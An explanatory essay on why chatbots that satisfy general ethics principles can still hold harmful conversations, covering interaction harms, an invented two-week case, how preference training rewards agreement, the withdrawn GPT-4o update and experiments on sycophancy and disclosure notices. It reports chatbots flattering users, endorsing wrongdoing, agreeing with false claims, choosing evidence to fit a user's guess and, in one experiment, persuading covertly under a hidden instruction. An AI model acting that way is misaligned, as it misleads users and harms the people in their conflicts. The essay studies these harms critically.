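# Ethical Design of Conversational AI: Why Chatbots That Meet General Principles Can Still Hold Harmful Conversations

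## What do the principles ask of a chatbot, and what is a harmful conversation?

Chatbots, or conversational AI, are programs that people use by talking or typing in ordinary language. Some answer customers' questions or help with school and office work, while companion chatbots offer friendship, romance or emotional support. Ethical design means building a chatbot so that it does not wrong or harm its users or other people affected by their conversations. Most guidance on how to do this takes the form of principles. Governments, expert groups and companies have published many lists of them, and nearly all include transparency, fairness, accountability and privacy.

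The best-known lists of principles are older than today's chatbots and were meant for a wide range of systems, including recommender systems, predictive policing and financial risk analysis. Unlike most of these, a chatbot produces a conversation, which may run for weeks and in which the user's words shape what comes next. People who work on AI ethics disagree about whether general principles are enough for chatbots.

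### How a chatbot produces a reply

A present-day chatbot uses a large language model, a program that developers have trained on a very large amount of text to predict how a text continues. Given some text, the model computes a probability for each possible next word or piece of a word. The software picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation until the reply is complete. The pick usually involves some chance, so the same message can get different replies. Developers also use preference training to push the model towards the kind of reply that human or machine raters prefer.

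The text that the model continues is much longer than the user's latest message. It normally opens with a system prompt, which contains standing instructions from the operator (the company that offers the chatbot) and is usually hidden from the user. These instructions may set a name, a tone, subjects to avoid or a product to recommend. The whole conversation so far follows, and then the new message. The software sends all of this to the model again at every turn. This arrangement is older than large language models. *Ethical Challenges in Data-Driven Dialogue Systems* (Henderson, Sinha and colleagues, 2017) already described the typical system as taking the conversation history as its input.

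Each reply therefore depends on everything the user and the chatbot have written so far. A word the chatbot introduced in its third reply is still part of the input for its thirtieth, unless the conversation has become too long for the model to take in. In that case the software drops or condenses the oldest part.

A chatbot's memory feature carries information about a user from one conversation into later ones. The software extracts a few facts, stores them as notes and adds them to the input when the user returns. It cannot add independent knowledge of the people in the user's life, so the input contains only the user's account of a brother or boss and any interpretation of that account in the chatbot's earlier replies.

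### Where the principles come from

The European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019), written by its independent High-Level Expert Group on AI, sets out seven "key requirements". An AI system should support human agency and remain under human oversight, be technically robust and safe, protect privacy and handle data properly, be transparent, treat a diverse public fairly and without discrimination, benefit society and the environment, and have people who are accountable for it. The EU AI Act is binding law, but its preamble describes the same seven as non-binding ethical principles. "Principles" is the better word, since nobody can check "societal well-being" as it stands. Strictly speaking, a requirement is a checkable demand derived from a principle, such as a notice that the user is talking to AI.

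The High-Level Expert Group on AI moved towards checkable demands in July 2020 with a questionnaire, the *Assessment List for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence (ALTAI)* (2020). Organisations fill it in themselves, ideally with designers, lawyers, managers and front-line staff taking part. They may skip parts they think do not apply, and the group's members do not guarantee that a system assessed this way complies with any requirements.

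Less guidance has been written specifically for chatbots. For *Listening to the Voices*, Mildner, Bartl and colleagues (2024) interviewed 27 researchers, practitioners and frequent users about the ethics of conversational interfaces. They reported that guidelines tailored to these interfaces were scarce and that practitioners borrowed from the design of screens and menus instead. Korean researchers reviewed the existing general guidelines with chatbots in mind. They worked with the principles of transparency, explainability, predictability, accountability, fairness, privacy and control, and discussed how design could reduce biased data and unethical dialogue.

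The newest national list, also from South Korea, is the *대한민국 인공지능 윤리원칙* (2026), or "AI Ethics Principles of the Republic of Korea", which the government issued on 21 August 2026 under the country's framework law on AI. It consists of three values (human dignity, the common good of society and the sustainability of humanity) and seven principles: human-centredness, privacy, fairness and inclusiveness, accountability, safety, reliability and transparency. Like the European list, it has no legal force, but it addresses what can go wrong in a conversation much more directly. The preface names over-reliance on AI and the weakening of human autonomy as the main worries at the individual level, and the principle of human-centredness includes a duty to guard against over-reliance when designing and using AI.

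In explanatory notes, the South Korean government adds that over-reliance can come from the service as well as the user's attitude. It says a service can increase over-reliance by taking over too much of a person's judgement or by making its output hard to examine. It also says users should remember that AI may produce results that reflect the user's preferences. The government specifies that the notes must not be read as adding new duties, and a checklist for providers is still to come.

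### Six principles and how people check them

Transparency means that people can find out that AI is involved, what it can do and what its limits are. Explainability, a related principle, means that somebody can give the reasons for an output in terms that the person concerned can follow. The usual check is whether a chatbot tells users that they are talking to an AI system (identity disclosure) and warns them that it makes mistakes. Reasons or sources in the reply are commonly treated as an explanation.

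Predictability means that a system behaves consistently under the conditions its makers built it for. The European list covers this under technical robustness, as reliability and reproducibility. Developers check it by running large sets of test messages and counting the acceptable replies. Early chatbots handled small changes in wording badly. When Henderson and colleagues gave one the remark "Inside Out is really funny", it agreed heartily. When one letter was missing from the first word, it replied that it had not found the film funny. The South Korean government sets a looser standard under the heading of reliability. Providers need not foresee everything an AI system does, but they should define its purpose and permissions and notice when it goes beyond them.

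Accountability means that identifiable people or organisations answer for the system and its effects, and that anyone it harms can obtain redress. Checking for it mostly means confirming that there are logs, a named person in charge, records an auditor can follow, and a working way to complain.

Fairness means that the system does not disadvantage people because of traits such as sex, origin, religion or disability, and that all of them can use it. Testers typically send pairs of messages that differ only in a name, a dialect or a stated identity, and compare the replies. They also search the output for slurs and stereotypes. In an early test of this second kind, Henderson and colleagues had language models continue text from 100 stereotypically male or female professions and counted the gendered words that followed. About three quarters of those words were male after the male professions,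 and over 70% were male after the female ones.

Privacy means that an operator handles personal data only for a stated purpose, collects no more than that purpose needs, protects it, and lets people see, correct and delete data about themselves. Consent forms, security measures and deletion buttons are the usual evidence of compliance. The makers of Iruda, a Korean chatbot trained on private messages, failed on consent.

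Control means that people can direct, limit and stop the system. The European guidelines cover this under the "oversight" half of human agency and oversight, and the High-Level Expert Group on AI asks providers whether a person can intervene and whether there is a "stop button". Chatbot users have a rough equivalent in the settings for tone and memory, and they can always close the window.

These are sensible checks, and many products have failed them. But the checks cover either the product as a whole (its notices, logs and buttons) or one reply at a time.

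### Harm that no single reply contains

A conversation can be harmful even if it contains no obviously bad reply, such as an insult, a wrong dose or instructions for a weapon. In *Towards Interactive Evaluations for Interaction Harms in Human-AI Systems*, Ibrahim, Huang and colleagues (2025) use the term "interaction harm" for damage that builds up through sustained exchange with an AI system rather than from a single output. Their main examples are unsuitable attachments to a chatbot, social manipulation, and relying on one so heavily that one's own thinking suffers. They note that a person who talks to a companion chatbot every day for months may come to feel and decide differently, even if every reply would pass a standard safety test.

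Ibrahim and colleagues distinguish two ways a chatbot's behaviour can become harmful over a conversation. Harmful behaviour is compositional when each reply looks benign by itself but the repeated pattern is worrying. For example, a sympathetic reply to a lonely person is kind, but three hundred such replies that never mention another human being may help keep that person alone. Harmful behaviour is emergent when it appears only after several turns. As direct evidence of this, they cite experiments in which models' expressions of selfhood, emotion or relationship were much more common later in a conversation than in the opening reply. The main problem with single-turn tests is that grading one reply to one message would miss both kinds of behaviour.

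Another difficulty is deciding what to measure. A grader can find toxic language by reading a reply, but cannot tell from the text alone whether a friendly reply fostered dependence in the user. Ibrahim and colleagues conclude that evaluators must measure changes in people's beliefs, mood, decisions and reliance before they can say that a pattern of replies does harm.

In this invented case, Nora uses a general-purpose chatbot whose system prompt calls for a warm and supportive tone. Over two weeks, she talks to it about a quarrel she had with her sister Eva.

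| Day | What happens | Check passed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nora starts a conversation beneath a notice that this is AI and can make mistakes. She writes that Eva accused her, at a family dinner, of leaving the care of their father to others. The reply calls the remark hurtful and suggests a calm talk. | Transparency: the notice covers both the AI and its limits. |
| 3 | She pastes in a message from Eva and asks whether it is manipulative. The reply picks out two phrases that could be, and adds that one message is not much to go on. | Explainability: Nora can compare the reasons with the message. |
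| 5 | The memory feature, which she has switched on, stores a note that her relationship with her sister is painful. | Privacy: she consented, and can read or delete the note. |
| 8 | She pastes in another message. The reading is much like the last one. | Predictability: a similar question gets a similar answer. |
| 10 | She asks for a draft answer to Eva, has the chatbot make it firmer, edits it and sends it. | Control: every decision is hers. |
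| 12 | Her parents want her to make peace. She asks whether it is all right to keep away from people who dismiss her feelings. The reply is that many people find distance healthy, that the choice is hers and that a counsellor could help. | Fairness: a user of another sex, faith or dialect would get the same answer. |
| 14 | She tells Eva and her parents that she wants no more contact, and reports this to the chatbot. The reply calls it a brave step. | Accountability: the operator has logged every reply, and has a complaints form and a manager in charge. |

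No reply here is false, rude or biased, and none recommends a break with the family. The steady sympathy is the compositional part. Each reply starts from Nora's account, and in two weeks the chatbot never asks how the dinner looked to Eva or who was actually looking after the father. The praise on day 14 is emergent. On day 1 the same chatbot suggested a talk, and it would have been unlikely to praise a break. By day 14 its input included two weeks of grievances, its own agreeable replies and a stored note that the relationship was painful.

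The conversation may not have been harmful at all. Some people have excellent reasons to leave their families, and if Eva had been cruel to Nora for years, the same replies might have helped Nora. Nora might also have broken off contact without any chatbot. The example shows only that the six checks do not test whether the replies were harmful or whether they caused the break. If the conversation was harmful, it also harmed Eva and the parents, who never used the product.

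### Do the principles already cover this?

There is a straightforward case that the principles cover harmful conversations. They include more than the six checks, and the European list begins with human agency, which the High-Level Expert Group on AI explained as support for people's own decision-making. Nora's conversation arguably failed on that point. The group's 2020 questionnaire, published more than two years before ChatGPT appeared, also covered the effect of AI on "human affection, trust and (in)dependence". The group asked providers whether their system simulates social interaction, whether users could come to over-rely on it, and whether it risks creating attachment, stimulating addictive behaviour or manipulating people. It also asked what providers had done about each such risk and whether they had ways of detecting adverse effects on users.

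Societal well-being, also one of the seven, could cover Eva and the parents. The Korean principles of 2026 address over-reliance in their main text. On this reading, a provider that displays a notice, keeps its logs and ignores the rest has misread the principles, and the remedy is to read them properly. New principles would not help, because such a provider would ignore them too.

The opposing view is that such principles leave out something basic about how a system treats the person it is talking to. Seymour and colleagues (2022), in *Respect as a Lens for the Design of AI Systems*, argued that a system can be fair, just or "safe" in some sense and still be exploitative or coercive. They called the missing dimension interactional ethics. In moral philosophy, Brownlee's *On the Ethics of Interacting* uses the same term for the study of how people ought to conduct ordinary interactions with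 one another. In Brownlee's account, an interactional wrong shows disrespect, causes social pain and erodes healthy relations.

*Should agentic conversational AI change how we think about ethics?* (Alberts, Keeling and McCroskery, 2024) gives the fullest version of the argument for chatbots. It starts with the standard developers commonly use to judge language models, that outputs be helpful, honest and harmless, and observes that this standard extends older principles. Fairness becomes the avoidance of biased language, and transparency becomes honesty about what the model can do. These are properties of outputs, but whether a remark wrongs someone depends on who hears it, when, and what came before. The paper's example is a fitness message, "You took 0 steps today! Well done!", which could wrong the person who receives it even though every word is pleasant.

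People apply social expectations to machines even when they know the machines are not people. In an experiment from the 1990s, participants rated a computer's performance more highly when the computer was present than when it was absent. This tendency gets stronger as the cues become more human. Alberts and colleagues argue that if people experience a chatbot as somebody who treats them well or badly, that treatment matters morally in itself, whatever the machine can intend.

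From this they derive three kinds of harm. An interaction can hurt the user directly, through an insult or a patronising tone. It can influence the user's later actions by misleading or manipulating them. Small slights can also accumulate over a relationship, as when a chatbot repeats a mistake that the user has taken care to correct. Only this third kind is always an interaction harm in the sense above, since a single reply can insult or mislead. To counter these harms, they propose three duties of respect, based on psychological research into basic human needs: to affirm a person's autonomy, competence and self-worth. In practice, these duties include not steering users unduly, not acting for them without permission, not talking down to them, and remembering what they are sensitive about.

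Defenders of the general principles can answer that much of this is familiar. Their lists already include autonomy, and a duty not to manipulate users is hard to distinguish from the questions the expert group asked in 2020. Alberts and colleagues reply, in effect, that respect explains why such items matter and gives designers a sense of the spirit of decent treatment, whereas a checklist "can easily be subverted". But the two approaches conflict over privacy, because a chatbot that remembers a user's insecurities to avoid mentioning them has to store the kind of information that a strict reading of data protection would require it to delete.

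Nora's case is also difficult for interactional ethics. She would probably say that the chatbot treated her very well, since it took her experience seriously, never condescended and left each choice to her. A designer who thought mainly of her self-worth might have built the same product. The framework does provide grounds for criticising the chatbot, because its duties include not encouraging people in harmful behaviour, and respect can mean thinking someone deserves constructive criticism rather than flattery. But it leaves the choice between conflicting duties to context. It also gives little consideration to Eva, who was not part of the conversation, because it focuses on how the system treats its user.

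The general principles also have trouble with Nora's case because a provider can truthfully answer yes to "Did you take measures to mitigate the risk of manipulation?" after adding one line of warning text. The Korean notes on safety state that AI in continuing contact with a person can damage mental health, but they attribute this to repeated harmful or inappropriate replies. A reviewer would not have marked any reply Nora received as either. A conscientious provider might still have caught the problem by following users over several weeks and asking how their other relationships were going. The expert group's question about detecting adverse effects gives the provider a reason to look, but the provider has to work out for itself what counts as an adverse effect and how long to watch for one.

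## Why do chatbots side with users who are in the wrong?

For two weeks, every reply Nora received favored her side, although none was false. Researchers call this sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with, praise or excuse users whether or not they deserve it. The usual explanation is that preference training rewards agreement, because raters often like it.

### How training can reward agreement

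Preference training starts from a model that can already answer messages. It has four steps:

1. The model writes two or more replies to the same message.
2. Raters pick the reply they prefer.
3. Developers fit a scoring program, the reward model, to a large number of these choices. It gives any reply y a number, r(y), called its reward.
4. The developers adjust the chatbot so that replies with a high reward become more likely, with a penalty for moving too far from the model they started with.

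To turn choices into scores, developers commonly use the Bradley–Terry formula, which dates from the 1950s and works for any set of paired comparisons. The probability that raters prefer reply a to reply b is

P(a over b) = σ(r(a) − r(b)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

Only the difference between the two rewards counts. Equal rewards give 50%, and the probability approaches 100% as the gap grows.

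The fourth step has a formula too. A model's policy, π, is the set of probabilities it gives to the possible replies. Developers want a high average reward, but they subtract β times a standard measure of how far the policy has moved (the Kullback–Leibler divergence). The policy that does best on this combined aim is

π(y) ∝ π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β),

where π_ref(y) is the probability of reply y before preference training. In other words, one multiplies each old probability by exp(r(y)/β) and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. A small β means a weak penalty, so the reward has more effect.

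Suppose a man writes that he read his girlfriend's messages because she had seemed distant, and asks whether that was wrong. The chatbot could reply that anybody would have done the same, or that it was a breach of trust. If 60% of raters prefer the first reply, the gap in reward is ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.405. If the model was equally likely to give either reply before training, and β = 0.1, training multiplies the odds of the agreeable reply by exp(0.405/0.1), which is 1.5 to the tenth power, or about 58. At odds of 58 to 1, fewer than 2% of users will get the candid reply, although 40% of raters preferred it.

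With β = 1, the odds would have been 1.5 to 1, matching the split among the raters. Any smaller β exaggerates the majority's preference. At β = 0.1, even a 52% to 48% preference becomes odds of more than two to one.

In practice, a model chooses among an enormous number of replies, and developers usually stop training before it reaches the ideal policy. The reward model has to generalise from the messages that raters saw, so it may reward agreement in quarrels but not in arithmetic. The Bradley–Terry formula also puts all raters on one scale, so it treats a real disagreement between people who want comfort and people who want candour as noise around an average.

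The starting model is not neutral either. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (Batista and Griffiths, 2026) lists three possible causes besides preference training. A model may treat a request for help as a request for confirmation. It may favour whatever continues the user's story most smoothly, since it first learned to predict likely text. A stated opinion may also override learned facts in the later layers of the network. All of these may operate at once, and nobody has established how much each contributes.

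### The update that OpenAI withdrew

On 24 and 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT. ChatGPT then had 500 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. By Sunday the 27th the company had decided to change the system prompt, and on Monday it began to restore the previous version.

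The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, including a new reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check", and that user feedback sometimes favours agreeable replies. Memory also made the sycophancy worse in some cases, although the company had no evidence of a broad effect.

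A modest change in weights can do this, as an invented example shows. In this example, the primary signal scores a candid reply 0.2 higher than an agreeable one, and the thumbs signal scores the agreeable reply 0.4 higher. The candid reply leads by 0.05 if the primary signal has three quarters of the weight, but the agreeable reply leads by 0.1 if the two signals have equal weight. With β = 0.1 and even odds at the start, the chatbot goes from preferring the candid reply by 1.6 to 1 to preferring the agreeable one by 2.7 to 1, even though the raters' judgments are the same.

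OpenAI's checks did not stop the release. Its tests of the model's behaviour mostly looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update liked it. The safety tests that could block a launch dealt mainly with malicious users. Some expert testers felt the model was slightly off, but the company had no launch test for sycophancy and relied on the users' approval. OpenAI wrote this account within a week of the rollback and called it an early assessment. The account fits the theory above, but it includes no measurements, so it does not show how much the thumbs signal contributed.

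### What the models told people at fault

The withdrawn update was an extreme case of a common behavior. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, *Science*, March 2026) tested 11 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Mistral, DeepSeek and Qwen. The GPT-4o version it tested was older than the April update.

One set of test messages came from r/AmITheAsshole, a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they behaved badly. The researchers took 2,000 posts whose writers forum members had judged to be at fault, and asked each model for a verdict. On average, the models cleared the writer in 51% of cases. One writer had found no bins in a park and left bags of rubbish hanging on a tree. Forum members said visitors should take their rubbish home, but GPT-4o called the writer's intention to clean up "commendable".

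A model answering at random would also have cleared about half of these writers, so the 51% alone could reflect either flattery or poor judgement. Better evidence comes from 3,027 general requests for advice, for which the researchers had human answers from Reddit and professional columnists. The models endorsed what the user had done or planned to do far more often than the humans did.

The article in *Science* reports that the models endorsed users' actions "49% more often than humans" overall, which is a difference in percentage points, although it reads like a ratio. The counts are in the preprint of the same title by Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025). Among answers to the advice questions that took a clear position, humans endorsed the user's action in 39.1% and the 11 models in 87.4% on average. The gap is 48 points, which means the models endorsed users more than twice as often. A relative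 increase of 49% would have put the models at only 58%. The 49 appears to be the average of three figures: the 48 points here, 51 on the forum posts, and 47 on a set of 6,560 statements about deception, forgery and other doubtful conduct, for which there was no human comparison.

These percentages leave out answers that took no clear position, which made up between 57% and 86% of each model's replies to the advice questions and 68% of the humans' replies. When all answers are counted, GPT-5 explicitly endorsed the user in 39% of its replies, and humans did so in 12% of theirs. Two small models, from Mistral and Qwen, were about level with the humans, but most of the models did tend to side with the user.

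Three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States tested whether such replies change people's minds. In two of them, participants imagined they had written a forum post and read either a reply that sided with the writer or one that agreed with the forum. In the third, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own past with a chatbot over eight exchanges. The system prompt instructed the chatbot to treat the user's conduct either as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable" or as the opposite, and to be polite and empathic in both cases.

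In the live conversations, people who got the flattering chatbot rated themselves 25% more in the right than those who got the disapproving one, and were 10% less willing to apologise, make things better or change their own behaviour. The differences were larger in the imagined cases, at 43% to 62% for being in the right and 21% to 28% for willingness to make amends. When participants wrote a letter to the other person, 75% of those who got the disapproving reply apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who got the flattering one. Whether the chatbot's style was chatty or machine-like made no difference to these judgements.

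The flattering chatbot rarely mentioned how the other person might see things, doing so in fewer than one in ten of its messages. This was also the most noticeable omission in Nora's case. Even so, after the live conversations, people trusted its competence 8% more and its integrity 9% more than the disapproving chatbot's, and were 13% more inclined to use it again. In their written comments, they called the two chatbots objective or unbiased about equally often. Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026) found in *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* that a warning label can lower trust in a flattering chatbot but does not reliably lower its influence.

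The experiments compare an agreeing chatbot with a disapproving one and have no group that used a neutral chatbot or none at all. Cheng and colleagues left out a neutral version because people often read neutral replies as quiet approval. Other researchers have included one, for example in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), which concerns users' other relationships. Part of the difference between the groups may therefore come from the disapproving chatbot making people doubt themselves. In the live conversations that doubt may have been unwarranted, since the researchers had deliberately asked for ambiguous conflicts and nobody had established who was at fault.

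### Warmth makes it worse

Chatbots can also become more sycophantic even when their training involves no raters. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) rewrote chatbot replies from real conversations in a warmer tone, trying to keep the content the same, and trained five models to imitate the new replies. They then asked the models factual questions on general knowledge, medicine, common falsehoods and conspiracy theories.

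The original models had error rates between 4% and 35%, and the warm models' rates were 7.4 percentage points higher on average. The gap grew to 11.9 points when the user sounded sad and 11 points when the user suggested a wrong answer. In the paper's illustration, a user who feels down about everything suggests that the Earth is flat. The original model corrects this, while the warm one offers sympathy and agrees.

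To check that tone was the cause, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher trained three of the models on the same conversations in a cold style. The cold models did about as well as the originals, or better. The warm models kept nearly all their ability in mathematics and general knowledge on standard tests, and refused harmful requests as often as before, so a developer who ran only those tests would have found little wrong.

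All this concerns facts, where a wrong answer is easy to spot. The pressure to agree is probably similar in a quarrel, even though there is no correct answer to check against. Nora was upset, had her own view, and was using a product whose system prompt called for warmth. In experiments by Cheng and colleagues, a warm style did not make replies more persuasive, so the danger seems to lie more in what a warm chatbot endorses than in its tone.

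### Selective evidence and false confidence

A chatbot can mislead without saying anything false if it picks its evidence to suit the user. Batista and Griffiths show that this can mislead even a perfectly rational person who assumes the evidence is a fair sample.

Suppose a player must find the rule behind the numbers 2-4-6, and the true rule is that all three numbers are even. She thinks two rules are equally likely, "even numbers" and "even numbers that go up by two", and estimates that one in ten sets of even numbers would go up by two by chance. She proposes the narrower rule, and the chatbot gives her 8-10-12 because it fits her guess. If she thinks this is a random example of the true rule, it is ten times as likely under her guess as under the alternative, so her confidence should rise from 50% to 91%. A second such example takes it to 99%. Her reasoning is correct, but she has learned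 nothing about the rule because the chatbot chose the examples to fit her guess. A random example of the true rule would have had a nine in ten chance of showing that her guess was wrong.

Let p(h) be the user's belief in each hypothesis h, and suppose the user names one hypothesis, h*, with probability p(h*). The chatbot returns an example d drawn from p(d|h*). Averaged over the hypotheses the user might have named, the chance of seeing d is Σ p(d|h*)p(h*) = p(d), which is what the user expected beforehand. Bayes' rule gives the new belief p(d|h)p(h)/p(d), and its average over all possible examples is p(h) again. A large group of such users would therefore be no nearer to the truth after the conversation. Each user still grows surer of the hypothesis they happened to name, because the chatbot keeps giving them examples that fit it.

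Batista and Griffiths tested the game on 557 people, who played three rounds with a chatbot running on GPT-5.1. Among players given random examples of the true rule, 29.5% found it. With the default chatbot, which had no instructions on how to choose examples, 5.9% found it. This was no better than the 8.4% who found it with a chatbot told to confirm the player's guess. Players' confidence, on a scale from 0 to 100, rose by 5 points with the default chatbot and fell by 57 with random examples.

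The rise is small, so the experiment is stronger evidence that a default chatbot keeps people from correcting a wrong guess than that it makes them more confident in it. Praise seems to matter less than the choice of examples, since 11.8% of players found the rule with a chatbot told to validate them enthusiastically, twice as many as with the default. The game was also abstract and low-stakes, and the chatbot supplied all the evidence.

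### An experiment that points the other way

Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, asked whether ordinary chatbot advice pushes people further in the direction they already lean. They recruited 1,510 American adults and gave each of them ten of 30 decisions that economists often study, such as how much of $3 to give to a stranger, how much to invest in shares, what tax someone owes and whether to support an inflationary policy. Participants first said which way they were leaning, then either went straight to the decision or talked for about three minutes to a chatbot running on GPT-4o or GPT-5.2. In some conversations, the researchers used a system prompt to instruct the chatbot to help people feel confident in their leaning.

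The ordinary chatbot was sycophantic by the researchers' measure. It was 29 percentage points more likely to raise an argument if it suited the user, and 62% of the arguments it raised were on the user's side. In all 30 decisions, it also agreed and flattered more than it disagreed and criticised.

Yet people moved away from their leanings. Without a chatbot, those who leaned up and those who leaned down ended about 1.03 standard deviations apart. The conversations reduced this gap by 0.22, roughly a fifth, and both groups moved towards each other. The estimated gap narrowed in 25 of the 30 decisions, though the change was at least marginally significant in only ten. In decisions with a correct answer, people also became more accurate. Of 249 experts who read a description of the study, 82% predicted that the groups would move apart.

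The benefit disappeared with the more sycophantic prompt. In those conversations, 77% of the arguments favoured the user, and people ended up about as far apart as if they had talked to nobody. In the ordinary conversations, then, the information in the 38% of arguments that did not favour the user outweighed the slant.

Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that users expect a chatbot to be on their side and allow for that when judging its answers. The player in the number game above makes no such allowance, and the two theories differ only in this assumption. As evidence, they report that people who use AI at least weekly moved further from their leanings than others did. But frequent users may be better at getting useful information out of a chatbot, and the evidence on what caused the movement is mostly correlational.

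### Do these results conflict?

| Experiment | Task | Compared with | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheng and colleagues, live conversations | Discuss one's own past conflict | A chatbot that disapproves | Flattered users felt more in the right and were less willing to make amends |
| Batista and Griffiths | Guess a number rule | Random examples of the rule | Users of the default chatbot rarely found the rule and stayed confident |
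| Conlon and Schwardmann | Make economic and social decisions | No conversation | Users of the ordinary chatbot moved away from their leanings |

The experiments' results mostly do not conflict, because each experiment makes a different comparison. An ordinary chatbot can be better than no advice and worse than a candid adviser. When Conlon and Schwardmann compare more sycophancy with less, they find an effect in the same direction as the one in *Science*, with users holding more firmly to their original position the more the chatbot takes their side.

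A chatbot can explain a tax schedule or point out an investment risk that the user may not have known about, but in a family quarrel it knows only what the user has written. This would explain why advice helps in one setting and not in the other, but there is little evidence for this. Conlon and Schwardmann found no significant difference between moral decisions and the rest, but their moral decisions involved strangers and small sums, and nobody had to admit to hurting a family member. They accept that sycophancy may do more harm where people's identity is involved.

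The studies disagree more sharply about what users want. Cheng and colleagues found that people preferred a flattering chatbot to one that told them they were wrong, and concluded that companies have little reason to fix the flattery. Conlon and Schwardmann found that people rated a more sycophantic chatbot slightly less useful and slightly less enjoyable than one that already flattered them a little. People may well like a moderate amount of flattery, which would give companies a reason to keep sycophancy roughly where it is but little reason to increase it.

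One finding is that people became more confident both after conversations that made them more accurate and after conversations that left them with the wrong rule. Feeling surer after talking to a chatbot is therefore very weak evidence of being right.

None of the experiments compares using an ordinary chatbot with using no chatbot in a real personal conflict, which is the comparison that matters most here. The claim that chatbots make quarrels worse therefore remains plausible but unproven.

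### What current models score

The models in the *Science* article date from 2025 or earlier. Conlon and Schwardmann also tested newer ones, sending the opening messages from their experiment to 102 other models from 17 companies. These included GPT-5.6, Claude Fable 5.1 and Gemini 3.6 Flash, which powered leading products in September 2026. All 102 gave more arguments for the user's leaning than against it. About three quarters were less sycophantic than the ordinary chatbot in the experiment, and all were less sycophantic than the version with the more sycophantic prompt. Sycophancy has not risen or fallen significantly since 2024.

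So the problem remains but has not grown. These scores cover only first replies about economic decisions, so a model could do well on them and still tell the man who read his girlfriend's messages that he did nothing wrong.

### No principle against agreeing too much

None of the common principles forbids a chatbot from agreeing too much. A sycophantic chatbot can still carry an honest notice, give reasons and flatter all users equally. Even a rule against falsehood would miss much of the problem, because a chatbot can support a user just as easily by selecting true arguments as by inventing false ones. The European principle of human agency comes closest to forbidding sycophancy, but a provider can sincerely believe that backing users' choices respects their agency. The Korean notes mention that AI output may reflect the user's preferences, but leave it to the user to remember this.

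OpenAI released a sycophantic update in April 2025 even though its Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave, already discouraged sycophancy. The written rule was not enough because the company had no pre-launch test for sycophancy.

Such a test can work without anyone deciding how much agreement a user deserves, which no outsider knows in most quarrels. Conlon and Schwardmann sent each model the same decision twice, once from a user leaning each way, and measured how much the arguments changed. A developer could do the same with a quarrel by submitting Nora's account and then Eva's. A chatbot that tells each sister she is in the right has failed, whichever of them deserved support. But this would still be a single-turn test, and Nora's chatbot might have passed it on day 1, when it suggested a calm talk.

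## Why does telling people that they are talking to a machine not protect them?

Nora's chatbot displayed a notice that it was an AI before it wrote anything about her sister. This identity disclosure is the usual check for transparency, and the European Union has legally required it since August 2026. Two large experiments from the summer of 2026 suggest that it does very little for people who already know they are using a chatbot. One of them also tested intent disclosure, a statement of what the chatbot was trying to achieve, which worked much better.

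### What EU law requires

Article 50 of the EU AI Act has applied since 2 August 2026. A chatbot's provider, roughly the company that offers it under its own name, must design it so that people learn they are interacting with an AI system. According to the European Commission's *Article 50* page, this information must be "clear and distinguishable" and come no later than the first interaction. The duty does not apply if the fact is obvious to a reasonably well-informed and observant person, and some law enforcement is exempt. Chatbots already on the market got no grace period. National authorities do most of the enforcement, and fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, according to the Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*.

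The European Commission's non-binding *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) give more detail. One prominent notice before the first interaction is usually enough, but a line in the terms and conditions is not, nor is calling the product an "assistant". The notice must make clear that the user is dealing with something artificial, but Article 50 does not require the provider to reveal the chatbot's instructions. The guidelines come closest to this with AI agents, programs that book, buy or write to people on someone's behalf. An agent should disclose whom it acts for as well as that it is AI.

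The European Commission says the notice is meant to help people make informed decisions about the output, avoid over-reliance and "calibrate their trust". This assumes that people who know they are dealing with a machine will discount what it tells them. For the notice to have this effect, users must not already know that they are talking to a machine, and they must take in the notice, trust the chatbot less because of it, and change what they believe or do as a result. The Commission does not treat the notice as sufficient, since a chatbot that carries one can still break other parts of the Act. But the notice is the part of the Act that every provider of a public chatbot has to think about, so it matters whether the assumption is true.

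### A campaign chatbot with three kinds of notice

Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, tested it on 1,500 adults in the United Kingdom in the last week of July 2026, just before Article 50 took effect. They preregistered their hypotheses and analysis before collecting data. Each participant rated one of 60 policies on a scale from 0 to 100, exchanged two to six rounds of messages with a chatbot running on GPT-5.6 Terra, and then rated the policy again. The system prompt instructed the chatbot to argue for the policy with facts and evidence and not to reveal this goal. The policies and the prompt came from an earlier study of AI persuasion by Hackenburg and colleagues, and Rauchfleisch and Jungherr deliberately chose policies on which people had proved open to persuasion.

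One group saw a plain chat window. A second group first saw a card with the EU's official "AI generated" badge and a statement that they would be talking to a chatbot, not a person. They had to stay on that page for at least ten seconds, and a banner repeated the message throughout the chat. The third group saw the same card with added text stating that the chatbot had instructions to change their opinion, which position it would argue for, and that it was not supposed to admit this. Below that was the beginning of the actual system prompt. The chatbot was the same for everyone, and its server had no information about who had seen which notice.

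| Notice | Average shift towards the policy | Said afterwards that they had talked to a chatbot | Openly disagreed at least once in the chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12.6 points | 98% | 7.1% |
| AI label | 13.1 points | 99% | 7.5% |
| AI label with purpose and instructions | 6.3 points | 99% | 15.5% |

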